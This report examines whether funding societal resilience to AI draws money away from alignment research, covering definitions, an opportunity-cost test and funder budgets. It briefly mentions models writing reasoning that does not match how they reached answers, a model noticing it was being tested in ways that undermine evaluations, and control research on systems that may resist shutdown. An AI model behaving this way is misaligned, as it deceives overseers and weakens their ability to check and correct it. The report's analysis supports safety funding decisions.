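# Does Spending on Societal Resilience to AI Take Resources from Alignment Research?

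## What counts as hardening and what counts as alignment work

People who give money to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) can spend it on the AI systems themselves or on protecting society from the damage those systems might do. For example, a foundation with $10 million might have two applicants. One wants to build a network that detects new pathogens, because AI may help someone design a dangerous virus. The other wants to fund alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Whether a dollar for the first applicant means a dollar less for the second depends on budgets, people and political attention. Working this out from published spending figures requires first deciding which work counts as hardening society and which counts as alignment research.

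Both applicants are asking for things that funders already pay for or have costed. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for one named disease, so it can find unknown pathogens as well as known ones. IFP, a think tank in Washington, wants the US government to spend up to $100 million a year building a national metagenomic sequencing system. At that rate $10 million would last about five weeks, though it would go much further in a pilot. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) modelled three approaches that do not require knowing the pathogen in advance. Environmental sampling detected outbreaks fastest, followed by wearable sensors and then symptom tracking, but the first two lost their advantage when the disease spread very easily or made people visibly ill. For alignment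 research, *The Alignment Project*, a fund run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has offered researchers grants of up to £1 million each. At $1.30 to the pound, $10 million would pay for seven grants of the maximum size.

### The two kinds of work

Direct alignment work is research meant to make AI systems pursue intended goals, or to keep them under human control if they do not. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* splits the field into two questions: how to design systems that never attempt dangerous actions, and how to stop a system from carrying out such actions even when it may be trying to. Work on the second question is control research.

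Debate is a good example of the design question. Capable AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can assess claims it could not have checked alone. Other researchers study whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes models that presented a logical argument for an answer they had picked from a hint, such as the correct option in a test always being "B". Control researchers assume that alignment may have failed. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* gives two of their techniques: restricting what a system can do and having other models oversee it.

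"Control" also has a looser sense. In the Singapore Consensus, it covers any monitoring of a finished system with intervention where needed, including ordinary filters that screen a chatbot's replies. A budget line for "control" may therefore include a fair amount of routine product monitoring.

Societal hardening limits the harm AI can do but leaves the AI system itself unchanged. Examples include pathogen detection and incident response, which is the plans and trained staff that restore a service after something goes wrong. A hospital can also divide its computer network into isolated segments and keep backups offline, so that it can rebuild its records after an attack. None of these measures depends on knowing which AI model an attacker used, or whether they used one.

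### Capability modification and adaptation

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) drew a similar but not identical distinction. They trace harm through five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm occurs, and that harm has a wider impact. Interventions at the first two steps, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or releasing it in stages, are "capability-modifying". Adaptation covers the other three steps, and reduces the expected damage without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread.

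Adaptation takes three forms, which Bernardi and colleagues illustrate with spear phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent emails tailored to each recipient. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, as when a company hides its employees' contact details from criminals. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, through staff training or software that flags suspicious messages. Remedy limits the harm after an intruder has got in. For instance, a company could plant false documents on its servers beforehand, so that anyone who buys the stolen files cannot rely on them.

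Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why modifying capabilities will not be enough:

- It becomes less feasible as training gets cheaper and more organisations can build powerful models. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, on an estimate they cite, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.
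- Safeguards are not failsafe. Some developers leave them out, and small teams can remove them cheaply if they hold a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Weights also escape: Meta's Llama leaked online a week after Meta had made it available to researchers on request.
- Modification blocks good uses along with bad ones. A model stripped of virology is less use to a bioterrorist, and also to a student or a scientist fighting a disease.

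The evidence for the first reason has held up since 2024. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, puts open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones. But all three reasons mainly concern misuse by people, and apply less to a system that pursues the wrong goals inside the company that built it, before any outsider has access. They also support adaptation only as a complement, which is all Bernardi and colleagues claim, and leave open how much of a budget it should have.

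Bernardi and colleagues compare capability modification and adaptation to the two parts of climate policy, mitigation, which cuts emissions, and adaptation, which prepares for the warming that happens anyway. They cite an estimate by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. The same percentage for AI would be useful, but it would not show how much goes to hardening as opposed to alignment, because their categories divide the work differently. Capability modification includes staged release and banning abusive customers, neither of which is alignment research. Adaptation includes some work that is alignment research, since their defences against the gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers include investing considerable resources in making AI systems act as people wish, even where humans cannot supervise them effectively.

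### Resilience and defence in depth

Funders more often use the word "resilience", which has several meanings. Bernardi and colleagues define it as a society's capacity to adapt. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define it as the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and other harms caused by AI. In their examples for a biological attack, companies that make DNA to order can help resist the attack by screening orders for dangerous sequences. Contact tracing and early detection help a country absorb it, stockpiled vaccines and antibiotics help it recover, and stronger international biosecurity rules help it adapt before the next attack. They caution that there is little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against AI-related harm.

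Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) divide the subject differently in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, since they want to measure how prepared a country is. They separate vulnerability (background conditions such as poor population health), coping capacity (what is available immediately after a shock) and adaptive capacity (longer-term policies that reduce the risk). They also point out that resilience can mean an attribute, a process or an outcome. This makes spending hard to count, because two funders may both report spending on resilience and mean quite different things.

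Most of these sources treat resilience as part of defence in depth, which means using several independent layers of protection so that one failure is not fatal. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, explains the idea with a fire safety example in its article *Building global resilience to AI risks*. A building needs rules that make fires unlikely, but also smoke alarms, extinguishers and an evacuation plan.

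The benefit of having several layers of protection depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose three layers each fail one time in ten. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If a single weakness defeats all of them, they fail together one time in ten, and the second and third layers add nothing. An AI monitor built from the same model as the system it watches may well share that system's blind spots. A stockpile of antibiotics doesn't have those blind spots, which is a fair argument for having some protection outside the AI system. The argument is weaker for hardening that itself relies on AI, such as automated cyber defence.

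### The sorting rule

Most grants can be sorted by what would change if the work succeeded. Alignment and control covers work that would make an AI system pursue its intended goals more reliably or make its overseers better able to stop it from doing harm. Hardening covers work that would leave the AI unchanged but make a hospital, a power grid or a population harder to damage. Governance and advocacy covers work that succeeds by changing laws, government plans, company commitments or public opinion, whichever danger it concerns. The mixed category covers programmes that do more than one of these things and whose funder gives no breakdown. This report applies these four categories to every budget that follows, regardless of how the funder labels the work.

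A grant to build or run DNA synthesis screening counts as hardening, since screening doesn't change any AI system. The literature disagrees only about what kind of hardening it is. The Safety Report classes it as resistance, and Gandhi and colleagues treat it as adaptive capacity. It would be avoidance under Bernardi and colleagues' definitions, because it denies an attacker a key ingredient. A campaign for a law that makes screening compulsory counts as advocacy.

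Work that uses AI tools to find and repair software flaws counts as hardening, because the category is defined by what the money was for. Whether the spending left society safer overall is a separate question, and a harder one. The Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and reports that Google's Big Sleep agent foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw in 2025. But the same ability helps attackers, and a flaw that someone has found but nobody has patched is arguably worse than one nobody knew about.

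The value of an independent evaluation of an AI model depends on who uses the results. The Singapore Consensus places such evaluations under risk assessment, separate from both control and societal resilience, while the Safety Report includes third-party audits among its resilience measures. Some evaluations are easy to classify. The testing organisation Apollo Research concluded that its results for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 could not be reliable evidence of alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Work on that problem is alignment and control. An "uplift study", which measures how much a model adds to a would-be attacker's abilities, is harder to classify, since its findings might lead a developer to retrain the model or a health ministry to enlarge its stockpile. General funding for evaluation is therefore mixed unless the funder says what it is for.

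Founders Pledge's list of resilience measures includes mechanisms for shutting down a dangerous AI system and incentives for a misaligned system to cooperate with people. That label fits its framework, which divides layers by time, with prevention coming before a dangerous system is deployed and resilience covering what can still be done afterwards. This report instead classifies work by what it acts on. Developing a technical means of switching off a system that may resist is control research, and so is giving that system reasons not to resist. Drills that teach a ministry how to keep public services running after a shutdown are hardening.

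Human oversight divides in much the same way. The Safety Report treats it as resilience to keep a person in the loop so that critical functions continue when an AI system fails. A grant that helps a reviewer catch a model's harmful actions pays for control, while one that keeps air traffic controllers in practice in case the software stops working pays for hardening.

Training a model to refuse requests for weapons is a safeguard against misuse, but it doesn't count as hardening because it changes the AI system. Research on making such refusals last counts as alignment and control, because it concerns whether a model behaves as its developer intended. This stretches the term somewhat, since the bad intentions here are the user's. Rules about who may access a model count as governance.

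Some policy work is neither hardening nor alignment work. Founders Pledge gave $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, to study how the US government could spot early warning signs from advanced AI and work with companies to contain incidents. Founders Pledge described the grant as building resilience. It counts here as governance and advocacy, because it pays for research and recommendations to policymakers, which will lead to a detector or response team only if the government acts.

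### How one mixed item changes the split

The mixed category matters when somebody draws up a budget. A hypothetical funder might spend $10 million in a year: $4 million on alignment and control, $3 million on hardening, $1 million on governance and advocacy, and $2 million on a centre that evaluates AI models for several purposes.

| Where the funder files the evaluation centre | Alignment and control | Hardening | Governance and advocacy | Mixed |
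|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | $4m | $3m | $1m | $2m |
| Hardening | $4m | $5m | $1m | $0 |
| Alignment and control | $6m | $3m | $1m | $0 |

The funder appears to favour hardening by five to four if the centre is counted as hardening, and alignment by two to one if it is counted as alignment, though the grants are identical in every row. Real programmes leave just as much room for classification to change the apparent balance. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, files "AI model safety", including alignment science, under resilience, as Zaremba explains in *Resilience in the age of AI*.

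Comparisons over time are distorted more. If the invented funder files the centre under alignment one year and under hardening the next, recorded spending on hardening rises by $2 million and recorded spending on alignment falls by the same amount. The totals would change in the same way if every new dollar for hardening had come out of alignment research, but here no researcher has lost a grant. Distinguishing the two cases requires the list of individual grants.

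## Opportunity cost and when one budget takes from another

Whether resilience spending took money from alignment research depends on both where the money went and where it would have gone otherwise. Even a complete list of grants would show only where it went.

Economists define the opportunity cost of using a resource as the value of its best alternative use. Econlib, an online economics library, gives the example of a trip to the cinema, for which the viewer gives up the price of the ticket and also the pleasure of the book they would have read at home. For the foundation choosing between a pathogen detection network and alignment research, the opportunity cost of the network is whatever the same $10 million, and the staff time that goes into the grant, would have achieved elsewhere. This definition is hard to apply. Sampson, Leech and Garcia-Lorenzo (2023), in *Opportunity costs in health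 care*, call opportunity cost "a slippery concept" even in health services, where officials have to use it to decide which treatments to pay for.

### Three claims in one complaint

Someone who complains that hardening comes at the expense of alignment may be making three claims at once:

- The money would have gone to alignment. This is about the funder's behaviour. If the pathogen network had never applied, the foundation might have funded alignment researchers, but it might also have funded a malaria charity or kept the money.
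- The money would have bought useful alignment work. The foundation may already have funded every good alignment proposal it received, in which case another $10 million would have gone to weak ones.
- That work would have been worth more than the network. Two people can agree that good alignment researchers lost a grant and still disagree about this, because one of them expects an engineered pandemic sooner than a loss of control over AI.

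Each of these claims needs its own evidence. For example, an email showing that a foundation moved $10 million from its alignment budget to biosecurity would prove only that the money had been meant for alignment.

### The test

The three claims can be combined in one inequality. Let *a* be the displacement share, the fraction of each hardening dollar that would otherwise have gone to direct alignment work. Let *h* be the good done by the next dollar spent on hardening, *m* the same for alignment, and *o* the same for whatever else the funder would have paid for, all measured in the same unit.

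Without the hardening grant, a fraction *a* of the dollar does good at the rate *m*, and the remaining 1 − *a* does good at the rate *o*. The hardening dollar is worth spending if it does more good than that:

*h* > *a*·*m* + (1 − *a*)·*o*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *m* = 1, *h* = 0.5 and *o* = 0.1, so that hardening does half as much good per dollar as alignment and five times as much as the funder's other options. The condition becomes 0.5 > 0.1 + 0.9*a*, which holds when *a* is below about 0.44.

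| Displacement share (*a*) | Value given up per dollar | Gain or loss from hardening (*h* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.08 | +0.58 |
| 0 | 0.10 | +0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.325 | +0.175 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | about 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.775 | −0.275 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.50 |

So hardening can be a good use of money even for someone who is sure that alignment does twice as much good per dollar. As long as alignment beats the other options, the cut-off is (*h* − *o*)/(*m* − *o*), so it depends heavily on the neglected term *o*. If the funder's other grants were worth 0.4 instead of 0.1, the cut-off would fall from 0.44 to about 0.17.

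GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, makes a similar calculation with real grants. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) describes a programme that gives children preventive malaria medicine. GiveWell estimates a 20% chance that one of two large malaria funders would have paid in its place in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and a 65% chance in Togo. A funder that didn't have to pay would spend its money on something else, which GiveWell considers about 14% as valuable. On these figures, a GiveWell dollar keeps about 83% of its apparent value in Sokoto (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.14) and about 44% in Togo (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.14). This is one important reason why GiveWell rates the programme at about 30 times the value of cash transfers in Sokoto and only 11 times in Togo.

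The malaria case also shows that *h* is easy to overstate. If a health ministry would have built the pathogen network anyway, the foundation's grant frees the ministry's money for other things, and *h* should be the value of what the ministry buys with it.

Eckermann (2024), in *Aligning opportunity cost and net benefit criteria*, objects to judging a programme by what it displaces. Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative, but a budget under pressure may drop something else. The displaced service is the best alternative only if the budget was already efficient. Eckermann cites figures for the UK's health service in which displaced services had been producing a year of life in full health for £12,713, while the best expansion of an existing programme would have produced one for £2,000. A new treatment costing £10,000 per healthy year would therefore improve on what it displaced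 but cost five times as much as the best option.

The invented example has the same gap. At *a* = 0.2, hardening is worth 0.5 and the uses given up are worth 0.28, so hardening passes the test. But a funder free to move the dollar anywhere could give it to alignment and get 1. A grant that passes the test is better than what would have happened without it, but it may not be the best one available. Eckermann's stricter standard suits a funder who can choose any use. It is less suited to one whose mandate excludes alignment research, because that funder can't get the 1.

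### When hardening brings in alignment money

The displacement share can be negative if spending on one purpose raises spending on another, which is called crowding in. For instance, a donor might come to AI through a pandemic project and then start funding alignment researchers as well. Suppose each hardening dollar attracts 20 cents of alignment money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Then *a* = −0.2, and the right-hand side of the test is −0.2 × 1 + 1.2 × 0.1 = −0.08, so hardening would pass even if the hardening itself achieved nothing.

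The 1.2 counts all the money taken from other uses, which is the original dollar plus the 20 cents it attracted. People often forget to subtract what the attracted money would have achieved elsewhere. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) gives the example of a charity that spends $5,000 on "magic pills", which causes a government to spend another $5,000 distributing them. Together they save 1,000 lives. The government's $5,000 would otherwise have saved 250, so the charity's contribution is 750.

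Some apparent crowding in isn't real either. When charities advertise that a sponsor will match every gift, the gift generally doesn't change how much the sponsor gives them, as *What should "counterfactual donation" mean?* (2017) points out. Likewise, a hardening fund that says it has "unlocked" money for alignment may be describing money that alignment would have received anyway.

### Why the answer depends on who is asking

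Money is fungible if its holder can move it freely between purposes, and earmarked if it must be spent on the purpose it was given for. If Congress gives an agency $50 million that it may spend only on pathogen detection, the agency can't use that money for alignment grants, so *a* is 0 for the agency. Congress had more options when it wrote the budget, so *a* may have been higher for Congress.

An earmark may also fail to increase spending on its stated purpose. A foundation might be planning to spend $5 million of its general funds on pathogen detection when a donor gives it $5 million for that purpose alone. It can spend the donor's money on detection, as promised, and move its own $5 million to alignment. Alignment then gains $5 million, although the accounts show a gift to hardening.

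Economists sometimes avoid these complications by asking what would be best for society as a whole. *Using economic analysis to inform health resource allocation*, which draws on work in Malawi, criticises that approach because it generally ignores that there are many decision-makers, each with their own objectives and budget. For AI, differences between these decision-makers can determine whether spending on resilience takes resources from alignment research.

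If a fixed fund pays only for hardening and alignment, every dollar for one comes out of the other, so *a* = 1 and the test reduces to *h* > *m*. With *h* at 0.5 and *m* at 1, hardening fails. England's health service applies similar reasoning to new treatments. *Rival perspectives in health technology assessment and other economic evaluations* quotes the rule of the service's advisory body, NICE, under which a treatment is cost-effective if it produces more health than the programmes it displaces from a fixed budget. Few AI funds are limited to hardening and alignment, however. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme also covers AI's effects on young people, so a biosecurity grant there might come out of research on children and chatbots rather than alignment.

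A government minister choosing between biodefence and roads is in almost the opposite position. If the ministry was never going to fund alignment research, *a* is close to 0 and biodefence only has to do more good than the road. That may still be hard, because a road saves time and lives even though it does nothing about AI, and the minister has to count those benefits in *o*.

For the economy as a whole, money spent on alignment research or societal resilience would otherwise mostly go to ordinary consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how much a planner acting for everyone would pay to remove the risk that AI destroys humanity. Even using the AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low risk estimates, the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption every year, whereas actual spending on AI safety and alignment is close to zero percent. If that is even roughly right, both fields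 could grow many times over without competing for resources. But the 10% is the value of eliminating the risk entirely, which no available spending can do. The estimate doesn't measure how much another dollar of alignment research or resilience spending would reduce the risk.

Foundations with an endowment can also wait. Zaremba says the OpenAI Foundation plans to spend more than $1 billion over the next year, and $25 billion on AI resilience and life sciences in the years ahead. If a funder like that doesn't make a hardening grant today, it may make a different kind of grant in 2031 instead. A dollar that earns 5% a year grows to about $1.28 in five years. If the foundation would then give 30% of it to alignment, *a* is about 0.3 with a delay, and the harm from the delay depends on whether alignment research in 2031 would still come in time to matter.

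In AI companies the scarce resource is often computing power, and alignment research may compete for it with capability research and customer service rather than with hardening. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that starts with 50% of its computing power in research on more capable models, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. More for safety has to come from one of the other two. Cutting capability research delays the finished model, and customers lose more from the delay if the chips freed when that research ends can be used to serve them. In that case, it is better to take the computing power from customers now. If the chips can't serve customers, capability research should give up some as well. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", but also a warning in the same filing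 that leased or dedicated equipment may not suit the company if its needs change, so even this pool is only partly fungible.

### Marginal value and the 75/25 split

The test uses marginal values, meaning the good done by the next dollar. People more often know the average, which can lead to the opposite conclusion. For example, an alignment fund might have four projects of $2.5 million each, which do 1.4, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 units of good per dollar. To fund a $2.5 million hardening project that does 0.4 units per dollar, a sensible manager would drop the project that does 0.2. The swap would be a gain, even though 0.4 is below the fund's average of 0.75.

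A $10 million hardening programme of the same quality would push out all four projects and lose 0.35 on every dollar. *The ethics of aggregation in cost-effectiveness analysis* makes the same argument about health services, where each new treatment displaces a slightly more productive use of resources than the one before. So even if small hardening grants are found to do no harm to alignment, large ones might. As Sampson and colleagues note in discussing this work, the argument is weaker if the funder can buy part of a programme, since the funder can then stop before displacing anything better.

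Averages also mislead for another reason. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that if research doesn't happen now, someone will probably do it later, so a grant mostly makes it happen sooner. In a post on his "law of logarithmic returns", he argues that in a field with many different problems, total progress tends to grow with the logarithm of the money invested. Each doubling of the budget then adds about the same amount of progress, because researchers solve the cheap, valuable problems first. He cites drug development, where the number of new US approvals has grown roughly linearly while spending has grown exponentially.

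Suppose that alignment and hardening both have logarithmic returns, and that alignment has three times the weight. If *A* is the money spent on alignment and *H* the money spent on hardening, the total benefit is 3 ln *A* + ln *H*. The next dollar adds about 3/*A* if it goes to alignment and 1/*H* if it goes to hardening. The best division makes these equal, since otherwise moving a dollar would help. That happens when *A* = 3*H*, so alignment should get 75% of a fixed budget and hardening 25%.

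Of $10 million, $7.5 million would go to alignment and $2.5 million to hardening. At an even split, the next alignment dollar is worth three times as much as the next hardening dollar, so money should move to alignment. If alignment already gets 90% of the money, the next hardening dollar is worth three times as much, and money should move to hardening. Someone can therefore rank alignment far above hardening and still want a quarter of the money to go to hardening.

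The 75/25 split applies to everyone's combined spending. A funder with $10 million who finds that others have already put $10 million into each field should give all of it to alignment, because hardening already has more than a quarter of the $30 million total. If others had instead put nearly everything into alignment, the funder would have reason to favour hardening. This is why funders look at neglectedness, or how little a problem receives from everyone else relative to its size.

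The best split depends as much on the returns curve as on the weights. Cotton-Barratt expects the logarithm to fit badly at the very start and end of a field, and cites a study of scientific contributors that found logarithmic growth in mature fields but square-root growth in new ones. With square-root returns and the same 3 to 1 weights, the best split is 90/10. Alignment research is young enough that its returns could follow this curve. Logarithmic returns also guarantee that both sides get some funding, because the first dollar in an empty field has unlimited value on that curve. This result comes from the mathematics, so it isn't evidence for hardening.

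### Where the test breaks down

Some projects achieve little until they are nearly complete. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) gives the example of a farmer who has to clear a rock that takes two people to lift. One worker alone can't move it, so a farmer who judged the value of a second worker by what the first achieved would never hire the second. A national pathogen detection system may be similar. IFP proposes spending $100 million a year on one, and $10 million of that could be worth very little if nobody pays for the rest, but a great deal if it completes the system.

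For such projects it makes more sense to compare whole programmes than single dollars. Côté and Steuwer mention the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit that averages each contributor's effect over every order in which they could have arrived. It gives each of the two rock-lifters half the credit. Côté and Steuwer concede that it needs far more information than donors have. A donor who doesn't know how close a project is to completion can still multiply the value of finishing it by the chance that their money makes the difference, though they would have to guess that chance.

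A bigger difficulty is that nobody has measured *h* or *m* for AI. Even health economists, who have a common unit and years of data, disagree by roughly a factor of two about what displaced spending in England would have achieved. Eckermann uses an estimate of £12,713 per healthy year, while Sampson and colleagues describe work defending a range of £20,000 to £30,000. Funders' values for *h* and *m* rest on judgements about which AI dangers are likely.

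The displacement share is somewhat easier to study. Replying to a reader on GiveWell's blog, a staff member called its 20% and 65% figures "necessarily subjective guesses". But GiveWell has also looked at mosquito net distributions that a charity considered and didn't fund, and found that other funders paid for some of them. Researchers could follow up rejected alignment and hardening proposals in the same way. They wouldn't need an exact figure, because with a cut-off of 0.44 the decision is the same whether *a* is 0.1 or 0.3.

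The test also treats *h* and *m* as independent, although each can depend on how much the other field has achieved. Suppose a disaster happens only if an AI system escapes control (a 10% chance) and society then fails to contain the damage (a 50% chance), so the overall risk is 5%. Hardening that lowers the 50% to 40% reduces the overall risk by one percentage point. If alignment research had already cut the 10% to 2%, the same hardening would reduce it by only 0.2 points, and *h* would be a fifth as large.

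The reference article *Defense in depth* explains that halving the chance that a threat gets past any one layer halves the total risk. This is part of the case for spreading money across layers, and *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) concludes that it is usually best to invest significantly in prevention, response and resilience. In that paper, "resilience" has a narrower meaning than hardening: humanity's ability to survive and rebuild after a global catastrophe. The paper also gives no ratio for dividing money between hardening and alignment. Some hardening is useful even if no AI system escapes control. Pathogen detection, for example, would also work against a person who had removed the safeguards from a downloaded model, so progress on control would reduce its value less than that of defenses that only matter once an AI system has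 escaped.

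## How philanthropic funders have divided their money

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is probably the fullest public list of philanthropic spending on AI safety. Manifund runs an online platform for charitable grants, and its list covered 13 funders as of 1 November 2026. Their spending totals about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder, with $409 million in 2025 and $1 billion expected in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation is second for 2026, at $250 million, though it gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, goes from $60 million in 2025 to $200 million in 2026.

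These figures cover more than alignment research. "AI safety" in the digest includes governance and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people to work in the field). The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an extrapolation from a programme that also funds biosecurity, cyber defence and research on children.

Many of the other figures are the compiler's best guesses, and they can change a lot without any funder changing its plans. For Longview, *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026), the July edition of the digest, used the running total of AI grants on Longview's website. That total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June, and doubling the increase gives about $350 million for the year. The November figure of $200 million comes from recruitment material that Longview has since taken down.

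Some money also appears twice in the digest. Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, and BlueDot has its own row because it now makes grants too. Manifund doesn't expect such overlaps to change the overall picture, which seems right in this case because BlueDot's expected $11 million is under 1% of the 2026 total.

A bigger complication is that several funders share a donor. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient's money. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the 2026 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and he is one of the backers of Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to grant about $45 million in its first round. So three of the 13 rows depend partly on one person's decisions. In July the *ai safety funder bulletin* said that the big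 funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had all been in the field for a long time, and that few new donors had appeared even though AI had become far more prominent.

### Coefficient Giving's two budgets

Coefficient Giving is the best funder for comparing the two kinds of spending because it has published totals for its AI and biosecurity work side by side. The figures below come from its September 2026 post, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

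| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168m | $351m | over $1bn (forecast for the year) |
| Biosecurity | $30m | $65m | over $150m (by September) |
| Biosecurity as a share of the two | 15% | 16% | about 13% |

The 13% figure is too low because it compares part of a year's biosecurity grants with a full year of AI grants. If biosecurity grants continued at the same pace until December, their share would be about 18%. Coefficient's AI spending is uneven, though. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

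The AI row covers technical AI safety, fieldbuilding and security, and Coefficient's totals don't separate them. Technical AI safety is mostly alignment and control. Fieldbuilding could train alignment researchers or policy staff. "Security" could mean stopping thieves from copying a model's weights, or something closer to the cyber defence of hospitals and power grids. Under the sorting rule, the whole $351 million therefore counts as mixed, although alignment and control is probably the largest part.

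Coefficient also has a public database of grants, which the digest uses for its 2025 figure. The database lists 189 grants worth $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and 43 worth $85 million from the GCR Opportunities Fund ("GCR" stands for global catastrophic risks). There doesn't seem to be a published breakdown of these 232 grants by type of work. Someone could sort them individually, but the result would be incomplete because the database is missing some grants. When Manifund checked the two funds' lists for 2026, they added up to $287 million, less than Coefficient says it committed in August. The missing grants include $160 million to an organisation called Resolution and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which works on AI control.

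The database's totals for past years also change. Over two weeks in September, nine months after 2025 ended, the 2025 total for the GCR Opportunities Fund fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because Coefficient had changed the dates or categories of some grants. The $12 million difference is nearly a fifth of what Coefficient spent on biosecurity in 2025, so anyone comparing the two fields over time could easily mistake a correction for a change of priorities.

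Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme has its own team and managing director, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, and invites its own applications. In a call for proposals due in May 2026, it sought projects to prevent engineered biological threats and to improve the response if prevention fails. The team expected to direct more than $100 million during the year, and had passed $150 million by September. It gave AI as one reason for spending faster, because AI could make it easier for people to build biological weapons, and capable AI systems might misuse biotechnology themselves. But it also mentioned mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which well-intentioned scientists could create without AI. The biosecurity budget counts as hardening here, though part of it would make sense even without advanced AI.

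Manifund counts 43 of Coefficient's 119 grantmaking staff in AI-focused teams. These teams recruit separately. One of their recruitment posts, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, as much as the whole biosecurity programme gave in 2024.

The two programmes overlap in their support for individuals. Coefficient ran a single career-transition scheme for people moving into biosecurity or AI safety until September 2026, when it handed the scheme to BlueDot, which still funds both groups. The GCR Opportunities Fund may also overlap, since its name refers to all global catastrophic risks, although the digest counts all of it as AI safety.

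The programmes also draw on largely the same donors. Good Ventures, the foundation that Tuna and Moskovitz started, supplies most of the money. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that other donors provided more than $200 million in 2025, over twice as much as the year before. A separate team with its own call for proposals makes it less likely that a biosecurity grant takes money directly from an alignment grant, but Good Ventures can still decide each year how much each team may spend.

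Good Ventures also has many other uses for the money. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, so the $416 million for the AI portfolio and biosecurity was at most about 42% of the total. In 2026 it announced its largest grant ever, $276 million with GiveWell to the Against Malaria Foundation for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Without the biosecurity programme, some of its money might have gone to malaria or other global health work.

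Besides making grants, Coefficient and Good Ventures invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. By default, they donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that they have no financial interest in companies that AI policy would affect. If the shares keep their value, a dollar invested in a biosecurity company can later pay for bed nets, so its opportunity cost is lower than that of a dollar granted to a charity.

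### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, received a stake of about 26% in the company when it restructured in October 2025. The New York Times obtained the Foundation's tax filing for that year, and an extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) puts its holdings at about $167 billion by the end of December. It began the year with about $14 million on hand.

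Until then the OpenAI Foundation's giving was small, and little of it concerned alignment. In 2024 it paid out about $7.6 million, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). That included $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on "superalignment", OpenAI's term for aligning systems more capable than people, and $1 million to an AI safety fund. In 2025 it gave about $41 million, but $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations, so the digest's figure of zero for AI safety that year is about right.

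The Foundation's largest pledge, made in October 2025, is $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience. It hasn't said how much each will get, or by when. The sum is about 60 times what Coefficient spent on its AI portfolio and biosecurity together in 2025. At $1 billion a year it would take 25 years to spend, and resilience could get a modest share if most of the money goes to medical research.

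In March 2026, Taylor, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's board, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programmes. The resilience and life sciences spending counts towards the $25 billion, so the two figures shouldn't be added together. In September, the company OpenAI made a separate $1 billion commitment to cyber defence (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026).

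The Foundation announced its 2026 programmes one at a time:

- In April it announced $100 million for life sciences, starting with Alzheimer's disease.
- In May it set aside $250 million for work on jobs and the economy, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026).
- In June Zaremba, who runs the resilience programme, wrote that the Foundation was "working to finalize" more than $130 million in resilience grants.
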